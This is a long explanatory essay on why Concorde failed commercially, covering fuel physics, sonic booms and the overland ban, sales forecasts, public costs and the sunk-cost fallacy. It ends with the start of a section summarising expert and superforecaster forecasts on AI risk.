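Most of the difference comes from wave drag. Below the speed of sound, pressure disturbances travel ahead of an aircraft, and the air starts to move aside before the wing reaches it. Above the speed of sound, the disturbances can't get ahead, so they build up into shock waves, which are very thin layers where the pressure and temperature of the air jump. Creating shock waves takes energy, which the aircraft supplies by pushing against an extra force called wave drag. This force adds to air friction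 and the drag that any wing produces when it generates lift.

Designers can reduce wave drag by making the aircraft long and slender, with thin wings of short span. But a slender fuselage has room for few seats, and short wings produce little lift at low speed. Concorde took off at 402 kilometres an hour, compared with 278 for a Boeing 737-700, according to Live Science's *How did the Concorde fly so fast?*.

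Dietrich Küchemann, an aerodynamicist whose research helped shape Concorde's wing, proposed a rule of thumb for the best lift-to-drag ratio that designers could expect at Mach number M:

best lift-to-drag ratio = 4 × (M + 3) / M

This gives 18 at Mach 0.85, 10 at Mach 2 and 8 at Mach 3. It summarizes experience, so a clever design might exceed these values, but Concorde fell well short of them.

Concorde's engines made up for part of the disadvantage. A jet engine's overall efficiency is the share of the fuel's energy that becomes useful work, meaning thrust multiplied by distance. This efficiency was about 40% for Concorde at Mach 2 and about 33% for an early 747. Fast flight helps a jet engine because slowing the incoming air compresses it. At Mach 2, Concorde's intakes raised the air's pressure about sevenfold before it reached the compressor. The engines also wasted less energy in their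 exhaust, because its speed was closer to the aircraft's.

### The Breguet range equation

The Breguet equation, named after the French aircraft builder Louis Breguet, combines these quantities to show how far an aircraft can cruise on a given amount of fuel:

R = (h / g) × η × (L/D) × ln(m₀ / m₁)

R is the distance flown, h is the energy in a kilogram of fuel (about 43 million joules) and g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared). η is the overall efficiency of the engines, and L/D is the lift-to-drag ratio. The aircraft's mass is m₀ at the start of the cruise and m₁ at the end, and ln is the natural logarithm.

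The equation follows from the balance of forces. A kilogram of fuel does h × η of useful work. The drag on an aircraft of mass m is m × g divided by L/D, so that kilogram carries it a distance of h × η × (L/D) / (m × g). As the aircraft burns fuel it gets lighter, so each kilogram takes it further. Adding up these distances as the mass falls from m₀ to m₁ gives the logarithm.

To find the fuel for a known distance, we can group the first three terms as K = (h / g) × η × (L/D) and rearrange:

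fuel burned = m₁ × (e^(R/K) − 1)

The table applies this to the 5,550 kilometres between London and New York, using rounded figures. Concorde's final mass is made up of 79 tonnes for the empty aircraft, 10 for 100 passengers and their bags, and 15 for reserve fuel. The 747's is made up of 170 tonnes for the empty aircraft, 36 for 360 passengers and their bags, and 15 for reserve fuel.

| | Concorde | Boeing 747 |
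|---|---|---|
| Engine efficiency (η) | 40% | 33% |
| Lift-to-drag ratio (L/D) | 7.1 | 17 |
| K, in kilometres | 12,400 | 24,600 |
| Final mass (m₁), in tonnes | 104 | 221 |
| Fuel burned, in tonnes | 58 | 56 |
| Fuel per seat, in kilograms | 584 | 155 |

Concorde needs 3.8 times as much fuel per seat, which is the product of two factors. It burns 2.2 times as much fuel for each tonne it delivers to New York because of its low lift-to-drag ratio. It also has to deliver 1.7 times as many tonnes per passenger because a slender aircraft with large fuel tanks is heavy for the number of people it holds.

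The equation covers only the cruise, so it understates the fuel for the whole flight. Concorde also used afterburners, which spray extra fuel into the exhaust, to take off and to accelerate through the speed of sound. PlaneFYI's *Concorde* gives its consumption as roughly 16 litres per passenger per 100 kilometres, or about 710 kilograms per passenger for the crossing. A 747 also burned extra fuel in take-off and climb, so Concorde probably still used close to four times as much per passenger. PlaneFYI puts modern wide-body aircraft at under 3 litres, so the ratio has since grown to more than five to one.

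A fast aircraft makes more trips, which spreads the cost of the aircraft and its crew over more passengers, but Concorde was too small to benefit enough. At about 2,150 kilometres an hour, its 100 seats produced 215,000 seat-kilometres per hour of cruising, while a 747 with 360 seats produced 324,000 at 900 kilometres an hour.

### What dearer oil did to the gap

The rise in oil prices after October 1973 greatly widened the gap in fuel cost per seat between Concorde and the 747, though the ratio stayed the same. By the cruise calculation, Concorde used about 142 more US gallons per seat than a 747. American airlines paid roughly 12 cents a gallon for jet fuel before the crisis, about 25 cents once the increase had reached their contracts, and about a dollar by 1981. The extra fuel for each seat therefore cost about $17, then $35, then $142. General prices doubled between 1973 and 1981, so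 this eightfold rise was about fourfold after inflation.

These figures are for a full aircraft, and the extra cost per passenger more than doubles if half the seats are empty. Even so, passengers who already paid first-class fares could tolerate an extra $35. The increase was a much bigger obstacle to selling supersonic seats at economy fares, which airlines would have had to do to fill hundreds of aircraft. The first oil shock therefore made a mass market less likely, though a luxury service was still possible.

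### How a sonic boom forms

The shock waves that cause wave drag also cause the boom. Each part of the aircraft that disturbs the air creates its own shock wave. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American civil aviation regulator, explains in *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) that these merge into two as they spread out, one from the nose and one from the tail. When they reach the ground, the pressure jumps, falls below normal and jumps back, and people often hear a double bang. Concorde's boom raised the pressure by about 2 pounds per square foot, or a thousandth of normal air pressure, but it was loud because the change was so sudden.

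Many people think the boom happens once, when an aircraft "breaks the sound barrier". In fact the shock waves form a cone that trails behind the aircraft for as long as it flies supersonically, much as a wake trails behind a boat. Everyone the cone passes over hears one boom. At Mach 2 the side of the cone makes an angle of 30 degrees with the flight path, so if the aircraft is 17 kilometres up, the boom reaches people about 30 kilometres behind it. (Temperature and wind bend the cone, so the true distance varies.)

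From Concorde's cruising height, the sonic boom covered a strip roughly 80 kilometres wide. An airliner that flew supersonically for 3,500 kilometres across the United States would expose about 280,000 square kilometres to the boom. At the average population density of the mainland states in 1970, about 7 million people would hear the boom from a flight carrying 100 passengers.

### The Oklahoma City tests

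In 1964 the American government was planning its own supersonic airliner and wanted to know whether people would put up with sonic booms. From February to July, Air Force jets flew over Oklahoma City on a schedule meant to imitate an airline's, producing 1,253 booms in all, with eight a day for most of the period and none at night. Paul Borsky of the National Opinion Research Center ran the survey of residents and reported the results in *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area*.

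Oklahoma City was a favourable place for the sonic boom tests. It had a large air base, and one job in four was in aircraft manufacturing, according to Slate's *Oklahoma City sonic boom tests terrified residents in 1964* (2014). The Chamber of Commerce celebrated the city's selection with a dinner. Residents still made 655 complaints in the first week.

The planners wanted booms of 1.5 pounds per square foot at first and 2.0 later, but the booms turned out weaker. Interviewers questioned almost 3,000 adults three times, without telling them that the survey was about booms. The table shows the typical boom strength measured within eight miles of the flight path and the share of people who said they could learn to live with eight booms a day indefinitely.

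| Period in 1964 | Median boom (pounds per square foot) | Could accept eight a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February to 19 April | 1.13 | Over 90% |
| 20 April to 14 June | 1.23 | 81% |
| 15 June to 25 July | 1.60 | 73% |

The share of people who were more than a little annoyed rose from 37% in the first period to 56% in the last. Almost everyone reported that the booms rattled their houses, and about 40% of those living near the flight path mentioned being startled or afraid. Fewer than 5% called the complaint office, but 70% didn't know where to complain. Residents also filed 4,530 claims for damage. The instrumented test houses showed no significant damage, and the Air Force paid only about 6% of the claims.

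Borsky based the main results on 2,033 people, leaving out the 29% who thought it improper to complain even when annoyed. Those people reported less annoyance than the others, so including them would make the booms look more acceptable. But the survey could not measure the effect of booms on people asleep at night, and the typical boom was weaker than Concorde's would be.

It is unclear whether people were reacting to stronger booms or getting tired of them. Borsky mostly blamed the increase in strength. But a commentary published with the survey, co-written by the official in charge of the government's supersonic programme, pointed out that the planners had lowered the intended strength for a time in July with no apparent effect on public reaction. If people were getting tired of the booms, then the 73% figure overestimates how many would have accepted a permanent airline service.

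Opinions about the programme also mattered. Among people who thought the airliner essential, the local booms necessary and the damage imaginary, 92% could still accept the booms at the end, compared with only 57% of those with the opposite views. Most American cities had weaker ties to aviation than Oklahoma City, so they would probably have been less tolerant. Even if only a quarter of the 7 million people under a single transcontinental flight path objected, that would be nearly 2 million people.

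### The ban and the routes left open

In 1973 the FAA prohibited civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. Its stated aim was to stop sonic booms, but it banned supersonic flight itself because researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom or reliably control one. Many other countries adopted similar rules. In 1978 the FAA also prohibited supersonic aircraft from causing booms on American soil while flying over the sea to or from the country, because people on the coast had been hearing Concorde.

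An airline could still fly Concorde below the speed of sound over land and accelerate over water. But the subsonic part of the flight saved no time, and it reduced Concorde's range because the engines were much less efficient at that speed. Concorde therefore needed routes that were mostly over water and short enough to fly without refuelling. With 80 tonnes of fuel burned and a final mass of 104 tonnes, the Breguet equation gives a range of about 7,100 kilometres, but take-off and acceleration reduced that.

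| Route | Distance (kilometres) | Obstacle for Concorde |
|---|---|---|
| London to New York | 5,550 | None |
| Paris to New York | 5,850 | Short subsonic stretch over France |
| New York to Los Angeles | 3,950 | Overland ban |
| San Francisco to Tokyo | 8,250 | Range |
| London to Singapore | 10,850 | Range, and long stretches over land |

The ban closed the American domestic market to the aircraft, which also burned too much fuel to cross the Pacific non-stop. That left the North Atlantic as the only large market that suited it.

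### Which limit was binding

A limit is binding if removing it alone would have changed the outcome. Without the ban on overland supersonic flight, Concorde could have flown from New York to Los Angeles in under three hours, and manufacturers might have sold enough aircraft to pay for an improved model. But it would still have burned about four times as much fuel per seat as a 747. If Concorde had matched the 747's fuel use per seat, airlines could have sold transatlantic seats for much less, and the aircraft could have had enough range to cross the Pacific, even with the ban in force.

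This makes fuel, along with the other costs of a small and complicated aircraft, the more important limit. The best evidence is the North Atlantic, where the ban had little effect and Concorde still carried only a small share of passengers. The Soviet supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, provides weaker evidence. It flew over land between Moscow and Alma-Ata without a ban, but Aeroflot ended passenger service in 1978 after 55 flights. The Tu-144 was also unreliable and burned even more fuel than Concorde, so its failure shows little about what a better aircraft could have done.

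Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, before the US ban on civil supersonic flight over land took effect in April and before the oil crisis began in October. Neither event can have caused that decision directly, but the FAA had proposed the ban in 1970, so the airlines had good reason to expect it, and it may have influenced them.

### The American attempt to lift the ban

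On 6 June 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14304, directing the FAA to replace the ban with a noise standard. The agency published its proposal on 2 July 2026 and took comments until 17 August, according to Knobbe Martens' *Supersonic Flight Could Return to the U.S. Soon* (2026). As of early December the rule was still a proposal. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* reports that Congress was considering its own bill in August.

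The proposal would repeal the speed ban but still prohibit booms above 0.11 pounds per square foot at ground level. That is less than a tenth of the typical boom near the flight path in Oklahoma City, even in the first and quietest period. Aerospace America notes that the limit is on pressure, not on loudness or annoyance. The FAA chose this limit because earlier measurements found only a low rumble or inaudible pressure changes at that level.

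The FAA expects airlines to comply at first by using a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at cruising height, so shock waves bend upwards as they descend. If the aircraft flies slowly enough, the shock waves turn back before reaching the ground. The American company Boom Supersonic demonstrated this on 10 February 2025 with the XB-1, a small test aircraft.

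Mach cutoff works only up to about Mach 1.15 in still, average conditions. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second at ground level and 295 at cruising height, and the limit is the ratio of the two. Wind and temperature shift it from day to day, so pilots would need good forecasts along the whole route. Between New York and Los Angeles, cruising at Mach 1.15 instead of 0.85 would save about 70 minutes. Cruising at Mach 1.7 would save more than two hours, but the rule would prohibit that speed for any aircraft with an ordinary boom.

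NASA is testing a way to make supersonic flight over land quieter. Its X-59, a single-seat research aircraft with a very long nose, is shaped to keep its shock waves from merging, so that people on the ground should hear a soft thump. NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026) reports that it first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026. A week later it reached its planned test conditions of Mach 1.4 and 55,000 feet (Ryan, *NASA X-59 Hits Planned Supersonic Test Conditions*, 2026), and it was still flying in late October (NASA, 2026). NASA plans to fly it over American communities and survey the residents, which would repeat the Oklahoma City study with a much quieter aircraft.

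Even a successful X-59 would not open the routes immediately. The proposed rule excludes low-boom flights above 0.11 pounds per square foot until there is more research, and the FAA does not expect an international standard for such flights before 2031. The agency must also issue final standards for noise around airports by 6 June 2027. Airport noise is hard to reduce because the engines that suit supersonic cruise produce a narrow, fast jet of exhaust, which is loud at take-off. Quieter engines move more air at lower speed, but they are wider and add drag.

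Boom's planned airliner, Overture, would cruise at Mach 1.7 and carry 64 to 80 passengers, according to the Cessna 120-140 Association's *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*. Boom began the project while the overland ban was in force and planned for Overture to fly at full speed over oceans, so it evidently thought an airliner could be profitable despite the ban. The company aimed to have Overture ready by 2029, but in October 2026 Scott Kirby, the chief executive of United Airlines, one of Boom's first customers, said the airliner would miss that date (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026).

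Boom ran the prototype core of its engine for the first time in November, according to Aviation Week's *Boom Fires Up First Superpower Engine Core Prototype* (2026). The company has also turned to making gas turbines for AI data centres, and *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (Kardoudi, 2026) reports that these will use the same core.

Overture's lower speed does little to solve the fuel problem. Küchemann's rule gives a maximum lift-to-drag ratio of 11 at Mach 1.7, compared with 10 at Mach 2. Lighter materials and engines without afterburners should help more, but subsonic airliners have improved too. If Overture enters service and fills its seats on ocean routes, it will show that a supersonic airliner can cover its costs without permission to make sonic booms over land.

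## Who bought Concorde and what it cost the public

Only two airlines bought Concorde, British Airways and Air France, and both belonged to the governments that had paid to develop it. They ordered nine aircraft between them and later received five more for almost nothing. In the 1960s, officials and manufacturers had expected to sell well over a hundred.

### From forecasts to orders

In 1959 a committee of British manufacturers and government engineers estimated that airlines might want 150 to 500 supersonic airliners by 1970. *They Meant Well* (Myddelton, 2007), a critical history of British government projects, reports that Aubrey Jones, the minister who took up the idea, later admitted that officials had not tried to work out the size of the market.

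The British Cabinet received two different sales forecasts in November 1962, the month it agreed to build the aircraft with France. A memorandum at the start of the month put likely sales at "substantially less than 170". Less than three weeks later the aviation minister, Julian Amery, said sales would be at least 150 to 170. Owen (2002) gives both figures in *Concorde*, the record of a seminar at which officials, engineers and airline managers looked back on the project.

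The table compares the main forecasts with the 14 aircraft that went into airline service.

| Date of forecast | Source | Forecast sales | Actual divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Aviation minister | 150–170 | 0.08–0.09 |
| 1968 | British Aircraft Corporation | 200–250 | 0.06–0.07 |
| End of 1973 | Manufacturers | About 40 | 0.35 |

The first two ratios are about as bad as those for the 1970s forecasts of nuclear capacity. The 1968 forecast was meant as a minimum, and it already assumed a ban on supersonic flight over land. The committee that ran the project was still using the forecast in 1972.

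Airlines seemed to support these forecasts. By 1967, 16 of them held options on 74 Concordes. Pan American, Air France and the British state airline BOAC, which later became part of British Airways, had eight each. But an option only reserved a place in the production queue, in return for a small deposit. Sir George Edwards, who ran the British Aircraft Corporation, called the options "phoney orders".

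An airline could want an option on Concorde without expecting the aircraft to make money. If Pan American had supersonic aircraft and its rival TWA did not, TWA risked losing its best-paying passengers, and a small deposit could protect against that. Airlines therefore took out the 74 options mainly because they feared each other, and the options would lose their purpose once no rival seemed likely to buy.

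### The American airliner and the lost options

President Kennedy announced an American supersonic airliner project in June 1963, and the government agreed to pay 75% of the development cost, later raised to 90%. Boeing designed an aircraft with wings that swung back in flight. It was to carry more than 300 passengers at 2.7 times the speed of sound, fast enough to require titanium where Concorde could use aluminium. The design was too heavy, and the programme's director joked that it could not cross the Atlantic with a full load.

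Boeing switched its planned supersonic airliner to a simpler fixed wing in 1969 and reduced its seating to 250. Congress ended funding in 1971 amid objections to the cost and noise. By then, American taxpayers had spent more than $1 billion, and no prototype had flown.

The cancellation removed Concorde's only Western competitor, but Owen thinks it made Concorde's prospects worse. That makes sense if airlines had taken out options because they feared their rivals. They no longer had to worry about a faster American aircraft, and Boeing's 747, in service since 1970, offered them much cheaper seats.

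On the night of 31 January 1973, Pan American gave up its options to buy Concorde. TWA followed within two hours, and American Airlines and Japan Airlines a few days later, according to Henri Perrier, a French engineer on the project. Derek John, who was then marketing the aircraft for the British Aircraft Corporation, blamed its short range and the delays. A few hundred more miles of range would have allowed flights from Frankfurt to New York. John thought 50 or 60 sales had been possible.

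Provost (2026), in a summary for Rolls-Royce's heritage trust, says orders collapsed after the oil price shocks, but the American airlines had already withdrawn. Higher oil prices did make it harder to find other buyers.

At the end of 1973 the manufacturers asked for another £150 million to develop a quieter Concorde with a longer range. They promised at least 130 sales and wanted to build 100 by 1982. British officials did not believe them. The factories had been equipped to make three aircraft a month, but in July 1974 the two governments agreed to finish the 16 production aircraft already in hand and build no more.

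### What the governments spent

The official development estimates, which cover both countries, come from Hansard (1974), the record of the British Parliament.

| Date of estimate | In the money of the time (£ million) | In 1962 prices (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 150–170 | 150–170 |
| 1964 | 275 | 250 |
| January 1970 | 730 | 478 |
| October 1970 | 825 | 523 |
| December 1973 | 1,065 | 575 |

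The cost estimate rose more than sixfold in cash terms but only about three and a half times after inflation. Myddelton attributes about a third of the real increase to revised estimates and the rest to extra work, as engineers enlarged the aircraft and redesigned its wings, fuselage and engines. Until 1968 the governments reimbursed the manufacturers' costs and added a profit. Later contracts were supposed to penalise overruns, but a company could still earn more by persuading officials to approve an improvement.

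The governments also lost money on building each aircraft. By the end of 1979 the British manufacturers had spent £366 million on production and received £146 million from sales of aircraft, engines and spares, according to Hansard (1980). The French manufacturers had spent 3,386 million francs and received 1,552 million. Receipts covered 40% of production costs in Britain and 46% in France, which left nothing to put towards development costs. More sales at those prices would probably have increased the loss, unless production had become far cheaper.

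Owen puts the total cost to British taxpayers at about £880 million, in the money of the years when they paid it.

### How British Airways made a profit

British Airways did not want to pay for Concorde either. In 1974 the airline expected to lose up to £25 million a year flying it. It bought five aircraft for £164 million and at first spread that cost over ten years, so its accounts showed a charge of £16.4 million a year regardless of how many passengers it carried.

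In February 1979 the government wrote off the purchase cost in return for 80% of any operating surplus. The airline also got two of the unsold aircraft, for £1 each according to Jock Lowe, a Concorde captain who later managed the fleet.

A House of Lords debate in Hansard (1981) shows the effect of the write-off. Earl Amherst said that in the current financial year the New York service had earned a cash surplus of £4 million and the Washington service had lost £2 million. With the old charge of £16.4 million, the combined surplus of £2 million would have been a loss of more than £14 million. Even the small surplus was in dispute, since Lord Glenarthur said in the same debate that Concorde as a whole would lose about £6 million.

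A trade minister's answer in Hansard gives a similar figure for the missing capital cost. If Concorde earned an operating surplus of £15 million over five years, it would need another £65 million in revenue to cover the aircraft and spares under the airline's normal accounting. If it earned £70 million, it would need another £10 million. The capital cost was therefore £80 million over the five years, or £16 million a year.

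In March 1980 another minister told Parliament that British Airways had never received an operating subsidy for Concorde (Hansard, 1980). This was narrowly true because the government did not pay the airline to fly. But it had given up the purchase price and was still paying the manufacturers to support the aircraft in service.

Because British Airways got its Concordes free, it could also use them differently. An airline normally keeps an expensive aircraft in the air as much as possible, to spread its cost over many flights. British Airways had no such cost to spread, so it could leave Concordes on the ground and concentrate on New York, where it could fill them. Managers then asked passengers what they thought the fare was. Most guessed too high, so the airline raised the fare to match the guesses.

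In 1984 British Airways took over the support costs, and the government gave up its 80% share, which Owen says had never produced anything. The airline also paid £16.5 million, which Owen describes as the price of the spare parts and Lowe as the price of the aircraft. Lowe said the support costs in the first year were higher than the old depreciation charge would have been. The later profits were therefore real, since the airline was paying the full cost of keeping Concorde in the air, but taxpayers had paid to develop the aircraft and largely paid to build them.

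The government recovered some of the money when it privatised British Airways in 1987. Brian Walpole, another former manager of the fleet, estimated that Concorde accounted for about £100 million of the sale value. Prices had more than quadrupled since 1972, so that was worth little more than £20 million in 1972 pounds.

### The crash and the retirement

On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde taking off from Paris ran over a strip of metal that had fallen from another aircraft. A tyre burst, debris hit the wing, and leaking fuel caught fire. The aircraft crashed at Gonesse, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground. Both airlines stopped flying Concorde that summer and resumed in November 2001 after modifications. By then the attacks of 11 September had reduced demand for transatlantic travel.

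Air France retired its fleet in May 2003 and British Airways in October. British Airways first called this a joint decision, but its chairman, Lord Marshall, later said that Air France and Airbus had forced it (Webster, 2003, *BA chief blames French for killing off Concorde*). Airbus, which had inherited the manufacturer's duties, would not supply parts after October, and the French would not share the extra cost of maintenance.

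Marshall had an interest in blaming others, but the explanation is plausible. Much of the cost of supporting an aircraft type is the same for ten aircraft as for a hundred, and only two airlines shared that cost for Concorde. The airframes were not worn out; in the 1990s British Airways expected them to last until at least 2006.

### What the saved time was worth

Concorde's benefit to passengers was time. A rough yearly value is:

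value of time saved = passengers × hours saved × value of an hour

In 1980 British Airways carried nearly 100,000 Concorde passengers across the North Atlantic, and about 86% of the traffic was business travel. Each saved about three and a half hours. The value of an hour is an assumption. At £50, several times what a well-paid manager earned per hour in 1980, the total is:

100,000 × 3.5 × £50 = £17.5 million a year

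That was less than 0.01% of Britain's GDP, and it is a gross figure. The social saving, as the first section defined it, would subtract the extra fuel and other costs of flying faster. Some of the hours saved were also worth less than a full working hour, because first-class passengers on a 747 could work or sleep. But some people enjoyed the flight for its own sake.

If the British government had instead earned 5% a year on £880 million, it would have received £44 million a year. The time savings alone would have matched that only if each hour saved was worth about £126, equivalent to a salary of £250,000 a year, or around forty times average British pay in 1980.

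Time spent on the ground doesn't change the calculation above, because the passenger still saves three and a half hours. It does reduce the proportion of the journey saved, as critics of supersonic travel sometimes point out. With three hours for getting to and from airports and waiting in them, the journey takes six and a half hours instead of ten, so the saving is about a third, compared with half for the flight alone.

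### Henderson's audit

The best-known estimate of the loss is in *Two British Errors* (Henderson, 1977), which covers Concorde and the Advanced Gas-cooled Reactor (AGR), a British design. David Henderson, who had been an economic adviser at the Treasury and then chief economist at the Ministry of Aviation during the 1960s, estimated that the two programmes had together lost £4.4 billion in 1975 prices. Kelsey (2023), in *When Missions Fail*, converts this to about £33 billion in 2023 prices and notes that it was at least 12 times what all British universities then spent on research and development.

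The AGR uses carbon dioxide gas to cool the core and graphite to slow the neutrons, while American light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. In 1965 the government chose the AGR for a programme of 8,000 megawatts, but no foreign country ever bought one. The Atomic Energy Authority, the state body that designed it, and the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state electricity company, had compared bids for the Dungeness B station and judged the AGR cheaper than an American reactor.

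Dungeness B, on the coast of Kent, was due to be ready in 1970. Its construction costs more than doubled after adjusting for inflation. Sources disagree about when it was finished because its two reactors each passed several milestones. The first began supplying electricity in 1983, which Kelsey gives as the completion date, and entered commercial operation in 1985. The second began supplying electricity in 1985 and entered commercial operation in 1989.

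Henderson used cost-benefit analysis, which compares what a project costs society with what it brings in and with what would have happened otherwise. For the reactors, the alternative was a series of American light-water reactors, at an assumed £132 per kilowatt in 1973 prices, so he counted only the extra cost of choosing the British design as a loss. He put that loss at £2.1 billion at most, which leaves at least £2.3 billion for Concorde.

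That is much more than the £880 million in cash. Inflation explains some of the difference, since British spending on Concorde was roughly £1.2 billion in 1975 prices. The rest is probably the return the money could have earned elsewhere, which such audits normally count as a cost.

Henderson also tried to value the benefits that Concorde's supporters said an accountant would miss. According to Myddelton, Henderson counted prestige and technical spin-offs as benefits, and engine noise and the difficulty of obtaining rights to fly over other countries as drawbacks, and the two almost cancelled out. He put the effect on the balance of payments at minus £28 million. All five items together were negligible compared with the main loss.

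The monetary values put on prestige and noise were necessarily guesses, but prestige would have had to be worth billions to change the conclusion. Some independent evidence on spin-offs comes from a 1971 British study, which surveyed Concorde's suppliers and found that most were doing fairly routine work.

Jean Rech, a French engineer on Concorde, argued at the 1998 seminar that European firms learned from Concorde how to work together and build large airliners, and that Airbus later benefited. France seems to have gained from this. In Britain, however, Concorde also took money from more ordinary aircraft. In December 1970 the Cabinet cancelled the BAC 3-11, a wide-body subsonic airliner, partly because it could not afford it alongside Concorde.

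### Whether the reactor benchmark was right

The physicist Richard Jones disputes the reactor half of the audit. In *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*, Jones (2024) argues that Henderson was too confident about what American reactors would have cost in Britain. Britain eventually built one, Sizewell B, which opened in 1995. Henderson's benchmark implied a price of about £800 million in 1987 money, but the actual price was £2 billion.

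An error of that size could remove much of the estimated loss, because the loss is the difference between two large numbers. For example, if an AGR cost £300 per kilowatt, the loss against a benchmark of £132 is £168 per kilowatt. If a light-water reactor would really have cost £250, the loss falls by 70%, to £50.

Sizewell B is an imperfect test, though. Britain built only one reactor of that design, so the price included all the start-up costs without any savings from repetition. Construction also began after the Three Mile Island accident and a long public inquiry. American reactor costs had risen severalfold by then, so a light-water reactor ordered in 1965 might have been much cheaper. Jones has shown that the £2.1 billion figure is unreliable, but not that the AGR was the better choice. Myddelton, writing 30 years after Henderson, still put the extra cost of the AGRs at £12.5 billion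 in 2007 prices, including interest.

Jones also points out that the AGRs went on to supply low-carbon electricity for decades, and some are still running. This is good evidence that Britain got something for its money, but it is a weaker reply to Henderson, because light-water reactors would have supplied low-carbon electricity too. It would count against the audit only if the real alternative had been coal.

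### What officials knew and what ministers told the Cabinet

Henderson blamed the way British government worked. State-employed engineers favoured both projects and dominated the advice that reached ministers. Civil servants respected departmental boundaries, so officials with doubts seldom shared them with other ministries. Advice was also anonymous, and nobody had to answer for being wrong. In *Plus Ca Change*, a 2013 article for a campaign group, Henderson still held the Atomic Energy Authority largely responsible for the failures in nuclear power.

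Kelsey checked this account against the government's archives, and much of it holds up for the reactors. In 1965 the Electricity Generating Board refused to give scientific advisers at the Ministry of Power the figures they needed to check whether the AGR was cheaper. Other officials there feared the pressure vessel's design was unfinished, but the Treasury did not know this. Sir Alec Cairncross, the head of the Government Economic Service, suspected the comparison of bids was biased. James Callaghan, then Chancellor, overruled the Treasury's doubts because reopening the question might harm exports.

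The archives support Henderson's account of Concorde less well, because officials had doubted the project from the beginning. In 1962 the Treasury did not believe Concorde could compete with subsonic jets. By the summer of 1970 officials at the Ministry of Technology, which was in charge of Concorde, were telling their own minister that it "is not an economic project" and that scrapping it would save about £150 million. Board of Trade officials urged their minister to argue for cancellation. Foreign Office officials thought withdrawal would do little harm to Britain's talks on joining the European Economic Community.

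The Cabinet heard little of this in July 1970; in Kelsey's words, "ministers hoodwinked the Cabinet". Geoffrey Rippon, the technology minister, had worked on Concorde as a junior minister when it began. In his paper, he said it was too early to judge the aircraft's economic prospects, and stressed export earnings and the need to keep the French friendly. Michael Noble, at the Board of Trade, did not discuss in his paper whether to continue the project.

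This is convincing evidence that lack of expertise was not the main problem by 1970, but it doesn't prove that a better-informed Cabinet would have cancelled Concorde. Edward Heath, the prime minister, later set up a small staff to give the Cabinet independent advice. In a November 1971 paper, its first head, Lord Rothschild, called Concorde "a commercial disaster" but still recommended continuing for political reasons.

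Kelsey also rejects Henderson's claim that the government learned nothing. Officials had assumed in the mid-1960s that factories would build 150 Concordes, but in 1973 they refused to pay for the improved version. Britain also later turned to an American reactor design. The government was slow to learn, but it eventually stopped spending on both projects.

### The sunk-cost error

A sunk cost is money already spent that cannot be recovered. The sunk-cost error is continuing a project because of what it has already cost. Biologists popularised the name "Concorde fallacy" for this error in the 1970s, when they asked whether animals make it too.

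A government deciding whether to finish a project should ignore what it has already spent and compare only future costs and benefits. Suppose it has spent £300 million on an aircraft, needs another £150 million to finish it and expects it to be worth £100 million. It should stop, because finishing would lose a further £50 million. But if stopping means paying £80 million in compensation, it should carry on, because the compensation is also a future cost and is larger than the loss from finishing.

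The Concorde treaty created such a penalty. It had no cancellation clause, because Amery feared the French might otherwise pull out. When a new Labour government tried to cancel in October 1964, its lawyers advised that France could sue and might win £200 million. Britain gave way in January 1965. It had spent less than £12 million by then (Hansard 1973), so sunk costs can hardly explain the decision. Roy Jenkins, then aviation minister, later came to believe that the French would not have sued, but the government did not know that when it gave way.

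By the middle of 1970 Britain had spent about £265 million on Concorde. This was the best opportunity to stop, since officials thought cancelling would still save £150 million. Ministers' recorded arguments for continuing were weak, but they concerned the future of exports, the aircraft industry and relations with France. Past spending may have influenced ministers more than they wrote down.

In 1974 the lawyers advised that Britain could escape from the treaty because the market had collapsed, but by then there was much less to gain from cancelling. A Treasury minister gave an estimate in Hansard that covered only the balance of payments up to 1986. Compared with cancelling, finishing the 16 aircraft would worsen the balance by £30 million if the airlines took only the nine they had ordered, and improve it by £10 million if foreign buyers took the other five.

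The Lords debate of 1981 contains clearer examples of sunk-cost reasoning. Lord Glenarthur said that taxpayers were entitled to something worthwhile for their investment. Lord Beswick thought it "nothing short of criminal" to throw away knowledge that had cost so much. By then the past spending was irrelevant, and the case for flying depended on whether fares would cover the remaining costs, as they soon did on the New York route.

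The sunk-cost, or Concorde, fallacy therefore describes what some of Concorde's defenders said better than it describes the main decisions. The costliest mistake came in 1962, when almost nothing had been spent. In 1973 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised the two governments for committing to a highly speculative aircraft in a single stage, with no later point at which either could withdraw.

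## What AI skeptics expect, no arrival or little effect

The most closely studied AI skeptics expect very capable AI to arrive this century. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week debate among 22 people who disagreed about the dangers of AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results.

Eleven of the participants were skeptics, and nine of those were superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and other specialists who were concerned about AI. The participants debated online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but neither had persuaded the other.

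| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 but is not widely deployed | 20.4% | 4% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| AI causes at least one very bad outcome within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

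The two groups' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe differed by a factor of about 170, but they nearly agreed on whether powerful AI would arrive. An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Powerful AI means AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The very bad outcomes include extinction, the loss of half the world's population and very low human well-being.

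### Why the skeptics doubted a catastrophe

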